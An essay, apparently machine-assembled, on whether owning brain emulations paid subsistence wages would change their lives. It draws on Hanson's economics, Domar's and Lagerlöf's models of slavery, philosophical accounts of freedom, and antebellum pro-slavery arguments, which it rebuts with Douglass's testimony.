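# Whether legal freedom matters for emulated workers paid subsistence wages

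## What emulated workers are, and what it would mean to own one

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. The economist Robin Hanson has written about them since his essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He is interested less in the neuroscience than in what people would earn, and how they would live, if they could exist as software and do office work. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he expects them to be very capable and very poor, with wages close to the cost of keeping them running. That forecast raises the question of how much slavery would change their lives. A worker who owns herself but earns only her upkeep spends most of her time working and consumes only that upkeep. The same is true of a worker who belongs to someone else, so perhaps her legal status would hardly matter.

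### A person as software

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does without necessarily reproducing the processes behind it. An emulation gets the same results by reproducing the system's internal causal processes at a chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation of her would find the memory or report that it was missing.

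Hanson calls an emulation an "em" and describes it as a device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in one person's brain and so has that person's mental habits and style. Its builders need not understand where those habits come from. The 1994 essay compares building an em to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, as long as she knows the language. The builders would need good models of the brain's small parts, such as cells and synapses, and a map of how those parts connect.

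This ignorance matters for the question of ownership. An emulated worker would arrive with ordinary human wants, presumably including the wish not to be pushed around, and nobody would know how to redesign her without them. (Hanson does allow for a limited set of tweaks, and an owner could choose whom to scan in the first place.)

Scientists are a long way from making emulated workers. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, of a male fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) counts 166,691 neurons in the fly's brain and nerve cord. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail measures about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

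If emulation did work, copying an emulated person would be easy by comparison. A machine would read the current state of one brain model and write it into blank hardware while the original kept running. There would then be two people with the same memories, skills and plans, and their lives would differ from then on. The copy would need no childhood or training and could start work at once. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one scanned person a "clan".

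An emulation could also run faster or slower than a human brain. In one calendar year, a "kilo-em" would live through a thousand years and a "milli-em" through a little under nine hours. Running cost, including storage, would rise and fall roughly in proportion to speed, and Hanson thinks this probably holds from a millionth of human speed up to at least a million times it. About half the cost would be hardware rent and the other half energy and cooling. Because cost is proportional to speed, an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed, so a faster worker has a larger weekly bill but also gets more done each week. An emulation short of money could also slow down to live on less, an option no human has.

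### Why copying would lower wages

Hanson's case for low pay, in the 1994 essay, turns on a single imaginary worker. An emulated contract lawyer, who has no feelings either way about there being more people like her, gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes that the lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Let *m* be the lowest income at which it would, *w* the going wage for contract lawyers, *E* the wealth that the copy starts out with and *r* the rate of interest. She then agrees whenever

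*w* + *rE* ≥ *m*.

*E* can be negative. If wages are well above *m*, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware, and the copy can repay the loan from her wages and still have a life worth living by her own standard. So the lawyer can make copies of herself without savings if she can find a lender.

The new copy competes with other contract lawyers, and the wage falls a little. If *w* is still high enough to pass the same test, another copy is made, and this continues until the wage has fallen to about the lowest income that any such lawyer would accept for a copy of herself. Even if most lawyers find this reasoning repellent and refuse to take part, it makes almost no difference, because a small number of willing ones can fill every post, as long as there are enough of them that they can't conspire to keep the wage up. Those who wanted more lose their jobs, and a large share of all contract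 lawyers end up being copies of the one who would accept the least. In trades where no emulation has any training, a copy can borrow money to learn the job, and the same thing happens more slowly.

The argument so far has wages falling to *m*, which could be a comfortable income. Hanson needs a second step, selection, to argue that they fall further, toward bare running cost. As wages drop, only people who value life on very little keep agreeing to be copied, and their copies share their temperament. Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people, since they are the most likely to repay a loan. Over many rounds of copying, he expects these undemanding workers to crowd out the rest, until wages approach the floor set by running cost. How close they get is a separate and important question.

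No one in this scenario coerces anyone. Each copy exists because someone with the same memories and tastes as the copy judged that its life would be worth having, and wages fall because workers are free to copy themselves. Ownership does not cause the fall in wages, so freeing every emulation would not by itself raise their pay.

The poverty would also be unfamiliar. Hanson points out that an emulation on subsistence pay need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical exhaustion, and that she could spend her free time in very comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings. She would have little free time, though, as he imagines her working about twelve hours of each day as she experiences it.

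Hanson attaches conditions to his forecast. Governments that coordinated worldwide to restrict copying could keep wages up, though he doubts that they could manage the surveillance required. Human minds must also still be worth hiring when emulations arrive, so the 1994 essay begins by supposing that artificial intelligence turns out to be hard, and the 2016 book assumes that AI research will be less than halfway to human-level ability at that point. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as still "likely a few decades away", so that order of events looks unlikely in 2026. The question about ownership is therefore what would follow if such workers existed and people still wanted their labour.

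### Ownership as a bundle of rights

To own something is to hold a number of rights over it, and an owner can have some of them without the others. A landlord who owns a flat may sell it but may not walk in whenever he likes. The law of slavery treats the ownership of people in the same way. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines slavery as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership", so a master need not hold every power. The international lawyer Jean Allain notes in his United Nations commentary, *Slavery Convention*, that the later treaties of 1956 and 1998 repeat this definition in substance. JURIST's *International Criminal Court issues new anti-slavery guidelines* lists possession, sale and the exclusion of others among these powers, and quotes the point that a person can be well fed, clothed and housed and still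 be a slave. By that standard, one worker could be a slave and another free even if their upkeep were identical.

Hanson's blog post *The Future of Slavery* (2016) instead treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three distinct property rights. Someone is a slave when another person owns all three rights, but owners have used them in very different ways, which Hanson sorts into four packages.

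Under *full control*, the slave decides almost nothing and owns almost nothing, and the owner threatens pain, and often inflicts it, to make her do particular things she would otherwise refuse to do. Hanson's examples are rowing a galley, digging silver and picking cotton. Under *mixed control*, the owner seldom resorts to pain, leaves many details of the work to her, and lets her keep some income or status, with which she might eventually buy her freedom. This was more common among domestic slaves and in jobs that required judgement or a pleasant manner. Free people sell similar control over themselves for short periods whenever they take a traditional job. Hanson says the main difference is how easily they can leave, so the harder it is to change jobs, the closer a job comes to this kind of slavery.

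The *debt* package leaves the worker mostly free to choose her job, her home and how she lives, as long as she pays what she owes. The payment may be a fixed sum, a share of her earnings or a mix of the two. This arrangement was common for slaves in the cities of the American South, and Hanson thinks taxation works in much the same way. In the *ransom* package, the owner sells the rights back to the worker, or to her and her associates. Since she rarely has the money, a ransom often turns into a debt to someone better placed to motivate and monitor her.

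Hanson concludes from this that full control is the main reason to dislike slavery, and that the other packages look much like arrangements that free people choose. The treaty definition gives a reason to disagree, since any one of the powers of ownership may be enough for an arrangement to count as slavery. The disagreement is partly about whether a right matters when its holder uses it mildly.

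His three rights also don't cover everything an owner could do to a worker who is software. Whoever fully owned an emulation could copy, edit, pause, slow down or erase her, and none of these is quite a matter of pain, actions or income. In his book, Hanson discusses copying separately. He observes that ems who can veto copies feel a stronger ownership of their own existence, and that some ems would let anyone copy and run them. Control over copying, like the other powers, could belong to the emulation or to somebody else.

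Three emulations in the same trade would then stand as follows.

| Who controls | Self-owned, no debts | Self-owned, in debt | Fully owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| her pain | herself | herself, except for rare penalties on default | her owner |
| her job and where she lives | herself | herself, while she keeps up payments | her owner |
| what she earns above running cost | herself | her lender, up to what she owes | her owner |
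| copies, edits and erasure | herself | herself, unless the loan contract gives some of this away | her owner |

Even the worker in the first column, who owns herself, rents the hardware she runs on, so she has to keep earning money or else run more slowly or stop.

Many of the contract lawyer's copies would start in the second column, because a loan paid for their hardware. How close they are to the third column depends on the loan's terms. Under the 1956 treaty, as Allain sets it out, debt becomes bondage when a debtor pledges her own services as security and either their fair value does not go towards paying off the debt, or their length and nature have no defined limit. A copy whose every payment reduces a fixed loan is outside that definition. But she took on the loan at one wage, and later copies will push the wage down while the debt stays the same size, so a loan that seemed quick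 to repay could take longer than her career. It is also unclear who consented, since the original agreed to the terms but only the copy, who remembers agreeing, has to repay the loan.

### Whether there is anyone to free

Freedom can be good for an emulation only if things can be good or bad for her. This report therefore assumes that emulations have experiences and that these experiences matter, though no one has shown this. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey. Hanson grants that some people will doubt whether an emulation feels anything, but replies that she must act just as if she did, so many people will believe she does. He is predicting what people will believe, which leaves open whether they would be right.

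Bryan Caplan, the economist Hanson's blog post was answering, rejects the assumption and forecasts that a large majority of ems are likely to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that most humans, and therefore the law, would not see ems as human, and that the people who made them could pick docile minds to copy. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks ems would not really be conscious and would feel no more than paper does in a shredder, while humans would become fabulously rich. His forecast doesn't depend on his view of consciousness, so someone who accepts it but thinks ems would be conscious would expect slavery on an unprecedented scale.

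Suppose Caplan is wrong about consciousness, and consider the contract lawyer again. Two copies of her start work on the same morning with the same memories. They run at the same speed on the same kind of hardware, draft the same sort of contracts for twelve subjective hours a day, and spend their evenings in identical virtual rooms. Each copy's work brings in exactly what it costs to run her. One owns herself, so she collects her wage and pays her hardware rent. The other belongs to a firm, which collects the same sum for her work and pays the same rent. An observer who followed both copies hour by hour might find no difference between them. Does the first copy have anything that the second lacks, and would it be worth anything to her?

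## The argument that ownership would make little difference

It is tempting to answer that the two copies of the contract lawyer are equally badly off, and that the one who owns herself has nothing much to show for it. People who reason this way usually run four claims together:

- (A) Owning emulations would earn almost nothing, so few people would bother to own any.
- (B) Owned and self-owned emulations would consume the same.
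- (C) Their lives would be alike.
- (D) Their legal status would therefore not matter.

The first claim is about owners and the other three are about workers. Slavery could be rare because it is unprofitable and still be terrible for the few people enslaved.

Hanson writes in the summary of his book that "low em wages remove most profits from slave ownership", though he grants that em slavery is possible. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he points out that supply and demand set the price of labour without determining who owns the labourer, and adds that historically "it was higher wages that enticed slavers". In a reply to Caplan published by Econlib (2016), he claims only that we lack good reasons to expect most ems to be slaves.

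Hanson also seems to reject the idea that poor free workers and slaves live alike. In 2015 an online reading group worked through *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the future of machine minds. One comment under *Superintelligence 18*, the group's post on the middle of chapter 11, reads: "Having a low wage is just not like being a slave." Hanson almost certainly wrote it, since the reply opens with "Hi Robin". He argues that nearly everyone in history was poor, and that a typical poor person still didn't live as a slave did. The person replying asks what the difference is supposed to be, since the poor can't travel much and work for others at things they hate in order to survive, and slaves in many societies had better housing. The next reply is that poverty doesn't require anyone to work for others, because most of history's poor were not employees.

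Having no boss doesn't help an emulation much if she has to pay rent on her hardware, because she always needs someone to buy her work. A peasant with a plot of land gained more from independence, since she could feed herself without finding a customer.

Bostrom is more pessimistic about the workers' position. According to the reading group's post, he thinks artificial minds might be much like slaves even if they are not literally slaves, and that selection might favour minds that like it. He is undecided about whether they would be happy. Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) reprints a passage in which he imagines an emulation so miserable that it wishes it had never been born, and comments that we don't know that life would not be like this. He then describes a happy version, with no injury or sickness and an office in a mountaintop palace. So Bostrom comes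 close to saying that free and owned workers would live alike, while Hanson, who supplies the economic argument, denies it.

### What an owner would earn

An owner's yearly profit from one worker is

profit = *V* − *R* − *E*.

An owner's yearly profit from an emulated worker is *V* − *R* − *E*, where *V* is what her output sells for, *R* is her running cost, and *E* is the cost of enforcement. Enforcement means watching her, stopping her from escaping, and covering the losses from anything she steals or sabotages. A buyer would pay at most the sum of these profits over her working life, with later years discounted at the rate of interest. If the profit is the same every year and she never retires, that sum is the yearly profit divided by the interest rate.

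Suppose an em costs 100 a year to run, enforcing ownership of her costs another 3, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If a year of her work sells for 300, her owner clears 197, which makes her worth 1,970, or almost twenty years of her upkeep. At that price, people would go to great trouble to capture her. Now suppose copying pushes the value of her work down to 102 a year. (The 2 above running cost represents what Hanson calls the extra payoff needed to get a second productive em to compete for the job.) Her owner would lose 1 a year and wouldn't want her even for free. If she owned herself, she could pay for her upkeep and have 2 left.

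A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, describes the em world as "the Domar model pushed to the point of absurdity" and considers an even smaller margin. If ems earned 0.1 per cent more than subsistence, a monitoring program that cost 0.1 per cent of an em's upkeep would use up the whole surplus.

The economist Evsey Domar presented that model in a lecture, *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), and published it as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). He wanted to know why Russian peasants, who were free in 1550, were serfs a century later. The Russian state needed more soldiers than it could pay from taxes, so it gave them land and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But Russia had plenty of land and was conquering more, so peasants could leave for the new territories, and landowners had to compete for those who stayed. Where land is that plentiful, a landowner must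 pay a worker about as much as the worker could make on his own farm, which leaves the landowner with almost nothing. So the state took away the peasants' right to move. Landowners no longer had to compete, and each could keep whatever his peasants produced above subsistence. That surplus was large, since Domar notes that serfs survived and even multiplied while working for themselves half the time or less.

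Domar sums this up by saying that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three.

He then considers the opposite case, in which the population keeps growing and technology doesn't improve. Land fills up, and an extra worker eventually produces barely enough to live on. A free man then costs little more than a slave, and is probably less trouble and more productive. Owning people "becomes pointless", and they go free "provided they stay poor". The landowner loses nothing, because land is now scarce and he can live on its rent.

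Copying would increase the number of emulations much faster than population growth increases the number of humans, and hardware would take the place of land. The result, according to another commenter on Overcoming Bias, is that whoever sells computing time could take almost everything a free em earns, because her alternative is not to run at all. Someone who wanted to live off the labour of emulations would do better to own the computers and let the workers own themselves. Who owned the hardware at the start would then matter a good deal. In Jonathan Conning's formal version of Domar's model, presented in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, the initial distribution of land is one of the factors that determine whether slavery or free labour prevails.

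### How well the history fits

The best-known problem for Domar's hypothesis is the Black Death. After 1348, plague left England with far fewer workers for the same land, yet serfdom did not come back. Domar admits that his hypothesis is of little use here. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) reviews historians who go further. Postan, and later North and Thomas, argued that scarcity made serfdom decline because peasants could leave for vacant farms and town workshops. Brenner denied that the ratio of land to labour affected serfdom at all.

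Domar resorts to a political explanation. The plague probably hit some estates harder than others, and a landowner who had lost most of his peasants would have wanted peasants on other estates to be free to move to his. So the landowners could not unite behind a return to serfdom. Domar is equally puzzled by the northern United States, where land was plentiful but farmers used few slaves. He considers whether the short growing season was the reason, but finds it hard to believe that slaves couldn't have worked on mixed farms.

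Labour was scarce in England after the plague and in the American North, but slavery or serfdom failed to take hold, so scarce labour can't be sufficient for either. The argument about emulations depends on a different claim, that ownership dies out when labour is plentiful, and Domar describes some cases that count against it. Serfdom can outlast free land as long as workers still produce well above subsistence, and the Russian state even imposed it on part of Ukraine in the eighteenth century, when no free land was left. He adds in a footnote that slavery may persist where everyone is at subsistence, because owners like the prestige or find slaves more reliable than hired workers.

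People would also have reasons to own emulations that are unrelated to wages. Hanson told io9 that thieves might steal a copy of someone's mind and torture it for secrets, or threaten to. Low wages would not prevent this. The claim that few people would own emulations therefore depends on owners wanting only to profit from ordinary work.

*Slavery and other property rights* (2006), by the economist Nils-Petter Lagerlöf, offers better evidence for the half of Domar's idea that matters here. It uses the Ethnographic Atlas, a data set on about a thousand human societies. Slavery was most common among those that farmed without ploughs but had metal tools. It was less common among hunter-gatherers, who lived far apart, and among plough farmers, who lived closer together. Technology and population rise together in these data, so the pattern can't show that crowding alone ended slavery.

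Lagerlöf's model is meant to explain the pattern. Land and labour produce output of *A*<sup>α</sup>*L*<sup>1−α</sup>, where *L* is the number of workers, *A* is the amount of land adjusted for how productive it is, and α is land's share of output. Everyone needs a subsistence ration *c* in order to work. A free worker earns what one more worker adds to output. A slave gets only *c*, but every slave takes up γ guards, who also eat *c* and produce nothing, so each working slave costs (1 + γ)*c*. The elite own the land in either case, and in a society of *P* people they receive

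free labour: α*A*<sup>α</sup>*P*<sup>1−α</sup>

slavery: *A*<sup>α</sup>(*P*/(1 + γ))<sup>1−α</sup> − *cP*

as long as free wages are above subsistence and the elite want to keep everybody as a slave or a guard. They choose whichever is larger. (In very thinly populated societies they do better to share the land equally, since they can't spare anyone to stand guard.)

The elite are indifferent between owning slaves and hiring free workers at the wage that makes the two payoffs equal. If guarding costs nothing, that wage is exactly *c*, so slavery is more profitable than hiring whenever free workers earn more than subsistence. If land's share is one half and there is one guard for every ten slaves, the wage is about 10 per cent above *c*, and the elite prefer to hire at any lower wage. In general, the wage exceeds *c* by roughly the cost of the guards, as in the simple profit formula.

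By slavery, Lagerlöf means only that someone holds a person's consumption to subsistence and takes the rest, so his model is not evidence that slavery and poverty are the same for the worker. He says that his slaves and guards could equally be taxpayers and tax collectors, and that if employers could collude to pay free workers only subsistence, this would make the workers slaves without any need for guards. On that definition, two workers with the same rations have the same status. That is a reasonable simplification in a model of what elites choose, but it assumes away the question about the two lawyers.

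### What happens if coercion raises output

Owned workers could be common even if owning them brought little profit. In a town with many competing bakeries, no baker earns much beyond a normal return, but there is plenty of bread. Similarly, owned workers could fill a whole trade at almost no profit per worker if they could undercut free workers.

Domar has a rule for when an owner would free his slaves and hire free workers instead. Write *P*<sub>f</sub> and *P*<sub>s</sub> for what a free worker and a slave produce, *W*<sub>f</sub> for the free wage and *W*<sub>s</sub> for the full cost of keeping a slave. The owner switches when

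*P*<sub>f</sub> − *P*<sub>s</sub> > *W*<sub>f</sub> − *W*<sub>s</sub>.

As wages fall to subsistence, free workers come to cost an owner no more than slaves, and he would switch even if free workers were only slightly more productive. But if slaves produce enough more than free workers, he keeps his slaves however low wages go. Domar knew this, and asked his audience to disregard the longer hours that a slave may have to work and his possibly greater reliability. For emulations, these are the most important omissions to correct.

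In the earlier example, running a worker costs 100, enforcement costs 3, and a free worker produces one unit, which sells for 102. If coercion raises output by 10 per cent, an owned worker produces 1.1 units, which sell for 112.2, and her owner makes a profit of 9.2. He and his rivals make more copies until the price of a unit falls to about 93.6, at which point 1.1 units sell for 103 and just cover the owner's costs. A free worker who produces one unit then earns 93.6 but owes 100. Slowing down doesn't help her, because her output falls in proportion to her running cost. She has to leave the trade, live on savings or stop running.

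| Effect of coercion on output | Owner's profit while a unit sells for 102 | Price where a unit settles | What a free worker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% lower | −6.1 | 102 | 2 |
| none | −1 | 102 | 2 |
| 2% higher | 1.0 | 101.0 | 1.0 |
| 3% higher | 2.1 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% higher | 9.2 | 93.6 | −6.4 |

Free workers can cover their costs only if coercion raises output by no more than enforcement raises costs, which here is 3 per cent. An owned and a free worker can therefore earn and cost the same only if coerced and free output are about equal. If coercion raises output by much more than it costs, no free workers remain in the trade, and if it lowers output, no one seeking a profit will own workers.

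Copying makes the economics of slavery harsher for ems than they were for humans. Hanson observes in *The Future of Slavery* that if slavery is legal and someone enslaves just one productive em, copies of that em could fill a whole slave sector. As with wages, the number of other ems who would refuse makes no difference.

Hanson nevertheless expects coercion to be inefficient in most jobs, because em work would be complex, and motivation and sabotage would matter more than they do now. An investor who wants a share of an em's earnings can lend her money, and he thinks "debt should be good enough". He concedes that some jobs would suit full control, because "the em world is big, with many corners", and that it would become easier to watch workers and stop them from escaping. Caplan thinks that owners would use threats as freely as Stalin's and Hitler's camps did. How well threats work on skilled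 workers is an empirical question that neither of them can settle from the wage level.

The cost of enforcement is equally uncertain. The commenter who thought that a monitoring program would use up the surplus also describes a way to avoid that expense. An owner could raise one em under very harsh punishment, make many copies of her, and only pretend that he would punish them. Each copy would remember the punishment and behave accordingly, and the cost of the upbringing would be spread over all of them. With enough copies, *E* is close to zero, and an owner in the example would profit even if his workers produced 1 per cent less than free ones.

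With margins this thin, small things could also lead employers to choose free workers. The same commenter notes that a minor legal obstacle would be enough, as would customers who preferred paying $101 for free work to $100 for slave work. If coerced and free workers are about equally productive, a ban on owning emulations would cost almost nothing. If coercion makes workers 10 per cent more productive, a ban would leave customers paying 102 for what would otherwise cost 93.6, and places that enforced it would lose business to places that didn't, as Hanson warns would happen with minimum wages.

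### Equal upkeep and similar lives

The claim that owned and free emulations would consume the same looks like the safest of the four, but even at wages of exactly 100 it depends on how many hours each spends not working. An emulation's upkeep includes those hours, and somebody has to decide how many there are. In an example Hanson gave io9, an em who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for all twenty-four. A copy who works for eight hours and then ends needs it for eight, so each hour of her work costs a third as much. Both are on subsistence pay, in the sense that their work covers their hardware and no more, but their lives are very different.

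An owner would make that choice for his workers, while a self-owned worker makes it herself. But customers pay only for her output, so a rival who rests less can charge less. If competition is fierce enough, she ends up working the hours an owner would have set. If wages stay somewhat above the minimum, she can afford to keep her evenings free. In the summary of his book, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to "within roughly a factor of four" of the cost of hardware and utilities. A worker who earned even twice her running cost could afford many things that an owner might refuse her. Free and owned workers would therefore consume the same amount only if wages fell to the minimum, which Hanson's estimate doesn't imply.

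Another comment on Overcoming Bias extends this reasoning from rest to pain. The commenter doubts that it matters who owns what rights. If the threat of pain makes people more productive, the argument goes, some free ems will threaten themselves, perhaps with an app or by hiring a service that watches them and hurts them when they slack. These ems will outcompete those who refuse. The commenter suggests that people don't do this today because competition among us is too weak to weed out those who refuse.

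With the example's figures, a free worker who pays 3 for such a service and produces 1.1 units has costs of 103, the same as an owned worker. Both break even when a unit sells for 93.6. The free worker works the same hours and feels the same fear, and her market earnings cover the same upkeep.

Hanson answers (the reply must be his, since the commenter writes back about "your book") that farming lasted ten thousand years, under strong selection and with slavery always possible, and that most wild animals are not constantly in pain. The commenter replies that farmers couldn't easily monitor work and apply pain, whereas the owners of emulations could. Animals may not be in constant pain, but they do live under a constant threat of it from predators, hunger and injury. Neither side has direct evidence about people doing skilled work on a computer. Hanson's examples are too weak because they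 count against constant pain, while the argument requires only a constant threat of it.

A better objection is that the monitoring service would work only if the lawyer could not cancel it at will. If she could switch it off the moment it was about to hurt her, she would, and knowing this, she would slack. To compete, she must therefore let someone else control her pain, at least for the length of the contract. Control over her own pain is one of Hanson's three rights, so she would be giving up part of her ownership of herself.

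So the argument doesn't quite show that rights make no difference. It shows that free workers under enough pressure would sell some of their rights, provided that they can. Whether they can depends on the law. A court that refuses to enforce contracts of this kind removes much of the advantage of signing one, and it removes it for everyone in the trade at once, so nobody who keeps her rights loses work to a neighbour who sold hers. (This holds only as far as the court's reach, and rivals in other places may still sign.)

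### Whether freedom is worth anything without money

If wages do fall to subsistence level, and free and owned workers keep the same hours under similar pressures, there is an old philosophical argument that their legal status wouldn't matter, because rights are worth little to people who lack the means to use them. Critics of capitalism have often made this point about factory workers, as did defenders of American slavery, for their own purposes.

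The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gives a careful version of this argument in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). A person has formal freedom if her rights are secure and she owns herself. She has real freedom only if she also has the means to do what she might want to do. Van Parijs uses this distinction to argue for an unconditional basic income. An emulation on subsistence pay has formal freedom but very little real freedom. Nobody forbids her to spend a year on mathematics instead of contracts, but within days she would be unable to pay to keep running.

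In his lecture *Freedom and Money*, G. A. Cohen argues that poverty is a lack of freedom, whereas many philosophers had described it as only a lack of means. They had said that a poor woman is free to travel by train but can't afford to. Cohen points out that if she boards without a ticket, the staff will put her off, with the law on their side. Other people are stopping her from doing what she wants, which is what a lack of freedom ordinarily means, and money would get them out of her way. The emulation who takes up mathematics is in the same position. When she stops paying for her hardware, it still works, but its owner shuts her down, with the law behind him.

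Both arguments show that a poor free emulation is less free than a rich one. But the claim that legal status doesn't matter depends on comparing a poor free emulation with an owned one, and neither philosopher gives that claim much support. Van Parijs counts self-ownership as part of real freedom and generally ranks it above having more opportunities. Cohen's reasoning counts against the claim even more directly. If money matters because it removes other people's power to stop you, then we should compare how much of that power others have over each emulation. Whoever rents hardware to the free lawyer can stop her. They can also stop the owned lawyer if her firm doesn't pay the rent, and her owner can stop her for any other reason he likes.

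To conclude that legal status doesn't matter, one would have to show that every right that comes with freedom is useless without money. That is plausible for some rights, such as the right to buy property, which does nothing for someone who will never have a surplus. It is much less plausible for rights of refusal, such as the right to refuse edits to one's mind, because saying no doesn't require money. A worker who refuses may still lose her job, and she may not be able to afford to go to court. How much these obstacles weaken each right has to be worked out separately.

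The claim that owning emulations would be unprofitable is also in tension with the claim that being owned wouldn't matter to them. In the example, the owner loses 1 a year because he spends 3 on enforcement to keep his worker from leaving, slacking or sabotaging the work. If she had nothing to gain from freedom and knew it, he could stop guarding her and earn 2 a year instead. At these wages, then, ownership is unprofitable because the emulations want to get away.

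The workers might be mistaken, and their human dislike of being owned might keep them resisting out of habit after there was nothing left to win. But then someone who says that ownership wouldn't matter can't appeal to what the workers would choose, and has to explain why they are wrong about their own lives.

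## The same argument about human workers, and what emancipation changed

Writers who defended American slavery in the 1850s made much the same argument about human workers. They claimed that hired labourers in the North and in Europe lived no better than Southern slaves, so the labourers' legal freedom was worth nothing. A few years later about four million enslaved Americans became free, and most of them stayed very poor. Economists still disagree about how much the freed people gained.

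### Slaves without masters

The Virginia lawyer George Fitzhugh, in *Cannibals all! or, Slaves without masters* (1857), accepted the common boast that free labour was more profitable than slave labour. He reasoned that if an employer makes more from a free man than a master makes from a slave, the free man must be keeping less of what he produces. He also argued that a master had to support his slaves in childhood, sickness and old age, while an employer owed his workers nothing once the day's work was over. Fitzhugh concluded that hired workers were slaves who had no master to look after them.

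One of his examples is a merchant or lawyer who retires on fifty thousand dollars. The money brings him three thousand dollars' worth of other people's labour every year without using up the capital. If he spent the capital on slaves, he could command no more labour and would have the trouble of governing them. Domar made a similar point about landowners over a century later.

Fitzhugh also compared Ireland with Jamaica, both under English rule. In Ireland, Englishmen took the land but left the people legally free, so the Irish had to pay rent or starve. He claimed that fear of hunger drove them harder than an overseer's lash, that they worked more than Jamaica's slaves for less than half the allowance, and that three hundred thousand of them died in a single season. He faulted earlier writers for never noticing that a labourer whose wages were less than a slave's allowance "was less free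 after emancipation than before". This equates freedom with consumption, which makes two workers who consume the same equally free by definition.

In *The 'Mudsill' Theory*, a speech to the United States Senate in March 1858, James Henry Hammond said that every society needs a class to do its drudgery. He called the North's hired labourers "essentially slaves". He said the South's slaves were hired for life and well compensated, while the North hired its labourers by the day and didn't care for them.

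Hammond himself thought that legal status mattered. He said in the same speech that white people should not be slaves, and that Northern labourers felt galled by their position because they were their employers' equals. He justified slavery for black people by claiming that they were inferior and content. He also conceded that Northern workers, though they lived from one day's wages to the next, could vote, and warned that if they combined they could use the ballot to overturn the government and divide up property. Henry Wilson of Massachusetts, a senator who had been a farm labourer and a shoemaker, answered Hammond two weeks later with a defence of Northern workers that *The Life and Public Services of Henry Wilson* describes with great admiration.

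Labour radicals also compared the two systems. Orestes Brownson, a preacher and editor who sided with the workingmen's movement, wrote in *The Laboring Classes* (1840) that slavery was less oppressive than wage labour, "except so far as the feelings are concerned". George Henry Evans, who edited a workingmen's newspaper, told an abolitionist in 1844 that he had cared most about black slavery until he noticed white slavery. Later in the century, "wage slavery" became a standard phrase of the labour movement. Fitzhugh was delighted with such writers and said the works of the socialists "contain the true defence of slavery".

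The radicals wanted to abolish wage labour as it then existed, while Fitzhugh wanted to extend slavery. Both could claim that hired workers live as badly as slaves, because the claim can equally be a complaint about wages or an excuse for slavery. Both sides also had reasons to exaggerate. Brownson's exception concedes a lot, since how people feel about being owned is a large part of the dispute.

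### Douglass on being poor and free

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, had worked both as a slave and for wages. He told a London audience in 1846 that people misused the word "slavery" when they applied it to drunkenness or to the lack of a vote. To him it meant one person's right of property in the body and soul of another.

Douglass took up the comparison with Ireland in *The Nature of Slavery*, an 1850 lecture given several years before Fitzhugh's book. He did not deny that the Irish were miserable, but he pointed to differences other than consumption. Even an Irishman in rags, he said, was the master of his own body, could emigrate without any law to drag him back, and could hold meetings and publish his grievances.

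Douglass's own life is a closer test of the argument. Before he escaped, he earned a dollar and a half a day as a skilled caulker in the Baltimore shipyards, and had to hand all of it to his master every Saturday. Douglass recalled that when he had earned six dollars, his master would sometimes give him back six cents as encouragement. He took this as an admission that he had a right to the whole sum. In 1838 his master agreed to let him hire out his own time. Douglass would find his own work and make his own contracts, but he had to pay his master three dollars a week and buy his own food, clothing and tools. Together these came to about six dollars a week, which he had to cover whether or not there was any work.

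The arrangement was the kind of slavery that Hanson calls the debt package. Douglass thought it a hard bargain, since it gave him a free man's worries while his master kept the benefits of owning him. He still preferred it to his earlier life, as "a step towards freedom". He had not gained leisure, since he was working day and night, but he managed to save a little every week. He was already planning to escape, so he may have valued the arrangement partly because it could help him do so.

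Frederick Douglass's first job as a free man was to carry a pile of coal into a minister's house in New Bedford, Massachusetts. *My Escape from Slavery* (1881) describes the two silver half-dollars he received and what it meant to him that no master could take them. Freedom did not make him prosperous. He applied for work as a caulker, but the white workers threatened to walk out, so he took general labouring jobs at a dollar a day. That was less than he had earned as a slave, but now he kept it. In *Life and Times, Second Part*, he wrote that he worked at least as much and as well for himself in those first years as he ever had for Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking slaves.

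He is one witness, and an exceptional man. But emancipation usually changes both legal status and workload, and his experience separates the two, because he kept working as hard as before and still thought his life was far better.

### What slaves consumed and produced

The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman reopened the comparison in *Time on the Cross* (1974). They estimated that slaves' diets contained more energy than those of free Americans in 1879, and that a field hand received about 90 per cent of the income he produced over his lifetime. They also calculated that slave farms in the South produced 28 per cent more than free farms there from the same land, labour and capital. They credited the gang system, in which a driver set the pace for teams of field hands doing closely coordinated work. Fogel later argued that gangs raised output by making each hour of work more intense,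 not by lengthening the day.

If these estimates were right, Fitzhugh would have been partly right about consumption, but critics challenged them. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), estimated that enslaved people received only about half of what their labour produced. Gavin Wright objected that the efficiency figures came from the 1859–60 season, when cotton was unusually profitable. Herbert Gutman pointed out that on one well-documented Louisiana plantation, Fogel and Engerman's average of 0.7 whippings per hand per year meant that someone was whipped every four or five days. Richard Steckel later found that enslaved children were badly malnourished and that enslaved infants died at twice the national rate.
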